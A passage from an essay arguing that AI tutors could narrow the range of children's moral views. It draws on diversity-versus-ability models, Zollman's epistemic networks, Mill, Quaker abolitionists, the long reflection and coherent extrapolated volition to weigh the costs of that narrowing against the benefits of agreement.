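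Over 50 trials, teams of ten randomly chosen programs reached an average value of 94.53 out of 100, while teams of the ten programs that did best alone reached 92.56. The best programs had similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

An example in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows how two different solvers can do better than two copies of the better one. There are four possible answers, from A (worst) to D (best). One solver can improve A to B and C to D, but gets stuck at B. The other can only improve B to C. The first does better alone, but two copies of it starting at A would stop at B. Together, the two different solvers get from A to B, then to C and finally to D.

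Hong and Page also presented a theorem about when random groups beat groups of the best solvers, and concluded that "diversity trumps ability". In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised both the theorem and the simulation. The theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it, because it needs a further condition, and Thompson argues that the corrected version is trivial. It allows unlimited copies of each solver, which an employer choosing among real applicants doesn't have. If there are six kinds of solver, fifty chosen at random will almost certainly include all six, which together always find the best answer. The best fifty out of ten thousand will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, which by assumption sometimes fails.

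Thompson also reran the simulation with teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These teams did worse than the median random team, so Thompson credited the random teams' success to randomness.

Romaniega, who sides with Thompson, lists replies by Kuehn (2017) and Singer (2019), and Singer defends diversity as the explanation. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, by Grim, Singer and colleagues, reports a broader test in which random teams of nine programs beat the nine best in 97.6 percent of 1,000 runs. But a program's success on one set of random numbers hardly predicted its success on another, so "best" meant little. When the researchers made neighbouring values more alike, so that skill carried over from one problem to the next, the best performers won. Random teams regained the lead when the programs could draw on a wider range of steps.

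"Diversity trumps ability" is therefore too strong as a general rule. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show whether or when it does. They do show that a team of the best individuals isn't necessarily the best team.

The most important condition for moral questions, which Romaniega spells out, is that all the solvers rank the answers in the same way. If the second solver in the example preferred B to C, the pair would stop at B. Anna's parents and Ben's parents may disagree about this kind of ranking. The result therefore gives some support to variety in how people look for moral answers. For instance, one person might ask who gets hurt, and another might ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The result doesn't directly support variety in what people count as a good answer.

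### Agreeing too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how a group can settle on the worse of two options even when all its members respond sensibly to the evidence. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his models with an example about doctors. An old drug works half the time, and a new one may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better so far and learns from their own and their colleagues' results.

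Suppose a new drug is better than the old one but does badly in its first few trials. If every doctor hears about those trials, they may all return to the old drug. Nobody then tests the new one, so no further evidence can correct the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, doctors who shared results with fewer colleagues took longer to agree but were more likely to choose the better drug.

Zollman (2010) found that strong initial opinions could have the same benefit, because stubborn doctors keep testing an unpopular drug. But the variety has to be temporary. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes Zollman's warning that limited communication and extreme opinions together work worse than either alone. The doctors then disagree for so long that they never settle on the better drug.

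Rosenstock and colleagues tested a wider range of cases and found that limited communication helps only when learning is hard. In Zollman's model, the better drug worked 50.1 percent of the time. With ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients per round, the benefit disappeared once the better drug worked 52.5 percent of the time. Larger groups also benefited less from limited communication. When 100 doctors all shared their results, they found the better drug in 99.12 percent of runs, after 20 rounds on average. When each heard from only two neighbours, they always found it, but they needed 1,977 rounds.

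Moral questions may be hard in this way, since the effects of a strict or flexible attitude to promises take years to appear and are difficult to compare. Even so, children could still talk to one another. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a group can keep some members working on the unpopular option while everyone shares what they learn. Anna's family could keep treating promises as binding and tell Ben's family how it turns out.

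Historical evidence for Zollman's mechanism is weaker than it once seemed. In the standard example, researchers supposedly abandoned the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers after a large 1954 study by Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach. Scientists showed in the 1980s that a bacterium is a major cause. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature of the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial explanation. They suspect that other clear examples of harm from too much communication will be hard to find.

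The broader idea that temporary variety helps has more support. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, reviewed several families of models and found that many ways of delaying agreement, including stubbornness and a little distrust of outsiders, improve the final solution to a complex problem. Experiments with people have given mixed results. In one large experiment, groups whose members could all see one another's solutions did best on complex tasks, because people kept trying different approaches anyway. Children who know what the chatbot tells everyone might likewise deliberately look for answers elsewhere.

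### Hearing and living other views

In Zollman's model, doctors can learn about a drug only if somebody prescribes it. John Stuart Mill thought something similar about ways of life, and in *On Liberty* (1859) he defended "experiments of living", in which people try different ones so that they and others can see how well each one works.

The book is better known for its case against silencing opinions. A silenced opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the prevailing opinion leaves out. Even if it is entirely false, Mill argues, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view and eventually what that view means. Chatbots could have the same effect without silencing anyone, because if fewer children acquire an opinion, the others will have fewer chances to argue with it.

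Mill says students need to hear opposing arguments from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, not only from their own teachers. A chatbot that presents both sides might summarize the strict view of promises accurately and still be less persuasive than Anna's father, who once missed a friend's wedding to keep his word. The experiment on feminism offers some evidence of this weakness, since GPT-4o addressed people's objections far less often when it argued for one side than for the other.

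Mill also feared that a general state education would mould people to be alike, and wanted any state schools to be one among many competing experiments. The same reasoning would favour many independent tutors, though only if families had a real choice between them.

John Stuart Mill's father raised him on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty, Mill fell into a depression from which poetry helped him recover, and he later argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991) develops the idea that people test a view of what is good by living according to it. On this account, a moral view is no longer tested once nobody lives by it.

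### The Quakers who opposed slavery

In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery. They appealed to the rule that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Many Quakers in the region owned slaves. The local meeting thought the matter too weighty to decide and passed it on, and the yearly meeting, the highest authority for Quakers in the area, declined to give a judgement.

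A few members kept objecting to slavery. Quakers expelled one of the loudest, Benjamin Lay, in 1738. In 1758 the yearly meeting began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776, 88 years after four members had objected to slavery, it forbade members to own slaves.

These dissenters disagreed with other Quakers about slavery but shared their religion and many of their standards for a good argument. They could therefore appeal to the rule about treating others well, which a slaveholding Quaker couldn't easily dismiss. Similarly, Hong and Page's solvers can build on one another's work because they rank answers the same way.

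Dissent of this kind may be rarer than people assume. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown says that although enslaved people had often fought back, there was no lasting and successful moral campaign against slavery before the British movement of the 1700s. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such campaigns to have arisen independently. If Brown is right, a major moral change depended on fairly few people, and a shared AI tutor that greatly reduced the number of dissenters could have a large effect even if people's average moral views stayed the same.

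But people can easily overestimate dissenters by remembering the ones whom later generations agree with. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton and a small number of followers argued that society should influence who has children, to improve the population. Their view, eugenics, won over many educated people, and about thirty American states passed laws allowing compulsory sterilisation. Most people now think Galton and his followers were terribly wrong. A group needs people with unusual views, but it also needs some way to test those views.

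Calling the Quakers right may also seem circular, since people today judge them by today's morals. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging the process that changed people's minds instead. This test gives some reason to think a new view is better if people adopted it because they reduced a bias or learned from an experiment in living, but not if they adopted it because one source told them all the same thing, even if that source was right.

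After slavery ended, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all had to work out by experiment what free labour meant. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that freed people challenged the terms they were offered, and that the resulting systems gave workers more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have. The abolitionists had rejected slavery but still had biases that people living under the new arrangements could help correct. If Anderson is right, a group of similar, well-meaning people can miss what someone in a different position would notice.

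### Different conclusions and different reasons

The mathematical results concern independent errors, search methods and beliefs about which option works better. None directly shows that a group benefits when its members reach different moral conclusions. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people draw unjustified inferences when they treat different kinds of diversity as the same.

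The spread of verdicts in a cohort is therefore an imperfect guide to how well the cohort could correct its mistakes. Anna and Ben might keep their opposite verdicts but both learn from a chatbot to weigh a promise against other considerations. If this way of thinking leaves out something important about promises, both children will miss it.

People can also agree for different reasons. A Quaker might oppose slavery because of the rule about treating others well, a lawyer because it violates a right, and a formerly enslaved person from having lived through it. If one of these reasons turned out to be bad, the others would still support the verdict. So the narrow range of values that Russo and colleagues found in models' reasons may be a greater concern for correcting errors than the similarity of the models' verdicts.

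Variety also has drawbacks. Hong and Page themselves caution that groups with members from different backgrounds often have more conflict and less trust. Smaldino and colleagues cite an analysis of many team studies, which found that only variety in members' specialist roles consistently went with better performance. Other kinds of variety usually had almost no effect or a negative one. The models of temporary variety also leave out much of what makes moral disagreement difficult, because the group members in them have the same goals and agree on which of two solutions is better.

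*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that the mechanisms that keep scientists' approaches varied can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. In moral matters, delay may harm other people even when the group eventually gets the answer right. During the 88 years in which Pennsylvania's Quakers moved towards forbidding slaveholding, some of them kept people enslaved.

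Few people would want to return to the range of views about slavery that existed in 1688, so a narrower range is not always worse. People can come to agree because they have argued, listened to those affected and seen the alternatives fail, or because they all asked the same source. A survey would show the same narrowing of views in either case.

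## What later reflection on long-term values asks of its participants

The long reflection and similar plans would leave humanity's hardest moral questions to later generations. If those generations had learned their morals from a few AI models, they might agree sooner, but they would find it harder to tell whether they agreed because they were right. This would do the most harm if they had to make irreversible decisions early and kept consulting the same few models while they deliberated.

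### Two plans for deciding later

*What is existential security* quotes the three-phase strategy from Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of a catastrophe that destroys its future is low and stays low. It then carries out the long reflection, and acts on the conclusions only afterwards. Safety has to come first because small risks add up. If the chance of such a catastrophe were one in a thousand each century, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving a reflection of 10,000 years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving one of a million years. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, an interview about the book, Ord says that people don't need to discover the fundamental nature of goodness now, and only need to avoid the futures that are clearly among the worst.

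William MacAskill has imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. They would start with different values and look for a goal that all of them could support. In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he suggests that AI systems could supply arguments and even new moral experiences, while people make the judgements. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it.

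This plan assumes that participants will disagree at the start, but MacAskill gives reasons to doubt that disagreement will last. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future* quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but may later set. It could set too early if the world's cultures converge before people have explored the alternatives. His model of a moral reformer is Benjamin Lay, whom the Quakers expelled. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* quotes MacAskill's view that progress needs "morally motivated heretics" who can endure ridicule.

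*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed having a superintelligent AI do much of the reflection. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His *volition* is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would apply this reasoning to everyone alive and to much harder questions. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would then look for wishes that these improved versions of people shared.

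A preference would count for more if more people shared it and held it strongly and consistently. A strong, clear preference among 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards one particular future. Yudkowsky already had doubts about including these rules in the AI's first version, which he expected people's extrapolated wishes to revise or replace.

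The plan includes everyone because the AI's designers can't trust their own morals. Yudkowsky imagines unusually cautious terrorists advising an atheist who is programming a superintelligence. They would tell him to distrust his present self and include the whole world, and he would give them the same advice. Including everyone protects humanity from one group's errors only if other groups don't share them. If a common tutor had given most people the same error, the AI would find more agreement and have more reason to act on it. If people knew more, including where they got the view, they might drop it, but they might also decide to keep it.

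### How much the starting point matters

Yudkowsky points out that an AI can't begin by asking what people would call wise if they were wiser, because it would first need to know what "wiser" means. It has to start from people's present judgement, and people in a long reflection would have to do the same.

How much a shared AI tutor narrows people's eventual conclusions depends on how reflection works. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who leave the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. If reflection is like this, people who start with similar views could eventually disagree widely, and the tutor's narrowing effect would almost disappear.

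The table compares this picture with three others. In each case, a tutor has reduced the spread of starting views from 1 to 0.80. The random walk would produce a spread of 3 even if everyone started with the same view.

| How reflection works | Effect of the narrower start |
|---|---|
| Everyone reaches the same conclusion from any start | None |
| Each person takes a long random walk | Final spread falls from 3.16 to 3.10 |
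| People refine their starting views but stay equally far apart | Final spread falls from 1 to 0.80 |
| Only people who start at least two of the original standard deviations above the average reach a certain view | Share who reach it falls from 2.3 to 0.6 percent |

The random walk separates people only if they take different steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect views to diverge partly because people may choose superintelligent advisers with different training and personalities. If everyone's advisers came from a few companies, many of their steps would be similar. With a correlation of 0.9 between people's steps, the final spread would be 1.24 instead of 3.10. The models people consult while reflecting could therefore matter more than the ones that taught them as children.

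A long reflection would also give moral views time to diversify again. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.5 between parents' and children's views, a shared tutor reduced the spread to 0.76 of its original level. If the tutor disappeared and nothing else had changed, the spread would recover to 0.94 within one generation and 0.99 within two. A reflection of 10,000 years would span about 400 generations, so one generation with unusually similar views could do little to spoil it.

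But *Long reflection* reports the objection that nearly eliminating existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and the enhancement of human abilities, which are the matters the reflection was supposed to settle. If the objection is right, that cohort, now at school, may have to make some of these decisions before the reflection begins.

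### Mistakes that nobody would challenge

Societies have overcome much cruelty and discrimination because the victims campaigned against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this won't work for every wrong. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't campaign. Future engineers might design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy serving people, though it might still be wrong to make them serve. In cases like these someone else has to object, and that person will probably have unusual views, which are the first to disappear when the range of moral views narrows.

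MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will ever both find the right moral view and act on it. They have more hope that a minority will, and that it will bargain with everyone else. For example, if most people cared little about digital minds, a minority that cared a great deal could pay them to treat those minds well. Partly because of arguments like this, MacAskill has raised his estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from less than 1 percent of what it could be to 5 to 10 percent.

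The minority could be as small as one person in a million. If views follow a bell curve, about 32 people in a million are more than four standard deviations from the average in a given direction. If the standard deviation then falls to 0.80 of its original value, only about one person in 3.5 million is that far from the average. These numbers are only illustrative, but a tutor that barely affected large minorities could still nearly eliminate very small ones.

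In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, MacAskill gave a related reason for opposing concentrated power. Any single actor probably has the wrong moral view, even after reflection, and people reflect better when they have to deal with others. A million people with the same outlook would share some of a single ruler's weaknesses, even if each had a vote.

### What agreement is evidence of

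MacAskill hopes that if there is a correct moral view, well-informed people with enough time would converge on it. He told the Future of Life Institute that if they didn't, he would become more doubtful that a correct view exists. A shared tutor would spoil this test, because it could make people agree whether or not there was a correct view.

Suppose ten people answer a yes-or-no moral question on which both answers seemed equally likely. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and all ten give the same answer. If they judged independently, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1. If they all copied a source that is right 70 percent of the time, the odds are only 2.3 to 1. An observer usually doesn't know which of these happened. If c is the chance, before they answer, that all ten will copy one source, the odds that their shared answer is right are:

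odds = ((1 − c) × 0.7¹⁰ + c × 0.7) ÷ ((1 − c) × 0.3¹⁰ + c × 0.3)

| Chance that all ten copy one source | Odds that they are right | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |
| 1% | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 10% | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 100% | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |

Even a 1 percent chance that people copied one source removes most of the evidence that their unanimous agreement provides. Ten independent people would all be right only about 3 percent of the time, but people who copy one source always agree, so unanimity is a reason to suspect copying.

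People often learn a view from someone and then check it. Nearly everyone learned Pythagoras's theorem from a teacher, but the consensus is still reliable because anyone can follow the proof. Moral arguments are harder to check, and the experiment on ChatGPT's moral advice suggests that people may not try.

People can also come to believe sincerely in something that their community first adopted under pressure. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval may be sincere, but it is weak evidence that polygamy is wrong, because the pressure might have produced it whether or not polygamy is wrong.

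MacAskill and Moorhouse have the same doubt about the spread of liberal values. They say the world's moral views are broadly converging on these values, although Jackson and Medvedev found that countries had moved further apart on most of the questions they studied. Any convergence might be an accident of which countries industrialised first or won wars, or it might come from the needs of modern economies or the advantages of conforming with trading partners. People brought up with modern values will tend to see the change as progress whatever caused it.

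Ord's *The precipice* (2020) makes the general point that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread. Rigorous debate makes truth count for more. A chatbot's default answer can reach millions of children without first holding up in debate.

### Why agreement might be welcome

Shared teaching has also spread moral views that few people would want to give up. Ord observes that people in the 1950s hardly thought of the environment or the treatment of animals as ethical matters, and that schools now teach children about both. If moral truths exist and AI tutors teach them well, a narrower range of views could be progress of the same kind.

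Much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes, or from errors in reasoning that people would admit if shown them. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. If a tutor helped them get the facts right and they then agreed, they would have lost nothing worth keeping. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human. A parent who believed this might see little reason to protect a child from its advice.

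Agreement could also prevent terrible conflicts. Someone who doesn't care about animals can threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does. If both cared about animals, carrying out the threat would hurt the person who made it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that on many moral views, the future could lose most of its value even if people used only a small share of resources to carry out threats. This is a powerful reason to want people to agree about what is terrible, but a weaker reason to want them to agree about everything else.

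Partial agreement can make compromise harder. Two groups that care most about worship but have different gods may have little to offer each other. Either could more easily make a deal with a group that cares mainly about nature, because their priorities differ. A tutor that gave everyone the same priorities but left them disagreeing about the details could therefore make bargaining harder.

Tutors could also teach children how to reflect without telling them what to conclude. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would reject open-ended reflection on what is good or would expect it not to change their minds. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) lists the ability and motivation to reflect among the things that would help a society steer itself well. MacAskill told Wiblin that AI should have broad "prosocial drives" but shouldn't promote a particular moral view. Prospect's review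 of his book also favours a society that values moral exploration and lets opinions compete.

A cohort taught this way might share a habit of reflection and still reach many different conclusions. But no method of reflection is completely neutral. For example, a child who learns to weigh every consideration has already rejected the view of promises that Anna's family holds.

### Whether books and AI could replace dissenters

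Books can preserve a moral view after the last person who held it has died. Future AI could also argue for that view, without getting tired or worrying about its reputation, and might be better than a human dissenter at finding a factual mistake or a gap in an argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person will be able to run billions of simulated reflections, with different starting points and millions of years of thought in each.

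People would still have to ask for the argument and take it seriously. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to advance it. People might likewise tell an AI to reflect on everything except their religion or their politics. Even those who listened might not be persuaded. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the difficulty to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

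Slaveholding Quakers already had the rule about treating others well in their Bibles. They changed only after people who firmly believed the rule covered slaves kept pressing them. Dissenters such as Lay suffered for doing so. When people accept such harm to themselves, others have some reason to think they mean what they say. An AI can defend any position without harm to itself, so its persistence gives listeners no such reason.

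An AI advocate also has nothing to bargain with, whereas the minority that protects digital minds does so by giving up something it owns. Yudkowsky's plan would count the wishes of living people, so a view recorded in a book would matter only if some of them would come to hold it. AI could therefore replace much of what dissenters contribute to an argument, but not their bargaining power or their votes. People could give AI advocates resources or votes of their own, but someone would then have to choose which views the advocates defended.

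### If there are moral truths

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If they are correct, good arguments might lead people with very different views to agree, in which case starting with a narrow range of views would do less lasting harm. An AI tutor that taught the truth would save time, but one that taught a falsehood would spread the error and make it look confirmed, because so many people would agree on it.

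MacAskill and Moorhouse think the correct moral view would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. If so, companies that train chatbots to give answers people like are unlikely to produce a chatbot that teaches that view. People might also learn the truth and ignore it, just as many accept that they should give more to charity but don't. If believing a moral truth always made people want to act on it, some would avoid learning it.

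A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, work out what makes the future valuable and try to bring it about. If so, reflection needs hardly any variety of moral views. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree, partly because people who learn what is good may still prefer something else.

### If values depend on the person

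Subjectivists believe that what is right depends on what a person prefers, or would prefer after ideal reflection. If they are correct, a generation whose views have converged hasn't missed any truth, and its members may just have fewer quarrels. Their agreement is also evidence only of their own attitudes.

People's starting attitudes may matter more if subjectivism is true, because there is no independent truth to lead people away from them. Some philosophers question whether subjectivists have any reason to correct those attitudes. By analogy, people check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a failing watch would be as good as any other. A subjectivist could reply that Anna might not want to keep a preference once she learned that it came from a company's choice of training data, but another child might learn the same thing and not mind.

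Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* questions whether an idealised version of a person can provide an authoritative standard of value. The problems it raises include circularity and indeterminacy. If there are many reasonable ways to idealise a person, they may lead to different values, and somebody has to choose among them.

A subjectivist's main objection to a shared tutor may therefore be about who shapes children's preferences. MacAskill told Wiblin that a handful of AI companies currently decide how AI systems use their discretion. Parents could reasonably object to this even if their children grew up content.

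MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if subjectivism is true, even very long reflection probably wouldn't produce full agreement. Two people who both wanted to maximise happiness would still have to choose the best experiences from a vast range, including kinds no one has ever had. Shared human preferences are much too vague to settle that choice. The essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so these differences could matter enormously. A tutor that made people's everyday moral views a fifth more alike wouldn't remove these differences. It could change many dissenters' minds and still leave the rest of the population needing to bargain.

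### If nobody knows which is true

MacAskill responds to moral uncertainty by keeping options open and committing only to things that seem good on almost any moral view. Yudkowsky similarly argues for starting with a collective process instead of granting everyone their own wish, because people could later move from the collective process to individual freedom but not back.

The same reasoning favours keeping moral views varied. A generation whose members disagree can still come to agree by arguing, but one that has lost this variety would have to rediscover the missing views. This advantage is smaller if variety can return later, so the case for variety is strongest when an irreversible decision will be made soon.

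Uncertainty might also tempt people to spread their own values while they can. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider someone with a billionth of the world's power. If people's values never converge, the future might have only a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if this person controlled everything. Becoming a hundred times more powerful would raise that to a millionth. If humans, aliens and AIs would all tend to reach the same values under good conditions, the future is already likely to be worth far more. In that case, improving its prospects by more than one part in a million would achieve more than seeking power, and they think a person who devoted their life to this could do it.

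They therefore recommend acting mostly as if broad convergence is possible. An AI company that followed this advice would have less reason to teach children its own moral conclusions and more reason to leave them able to find better ones.
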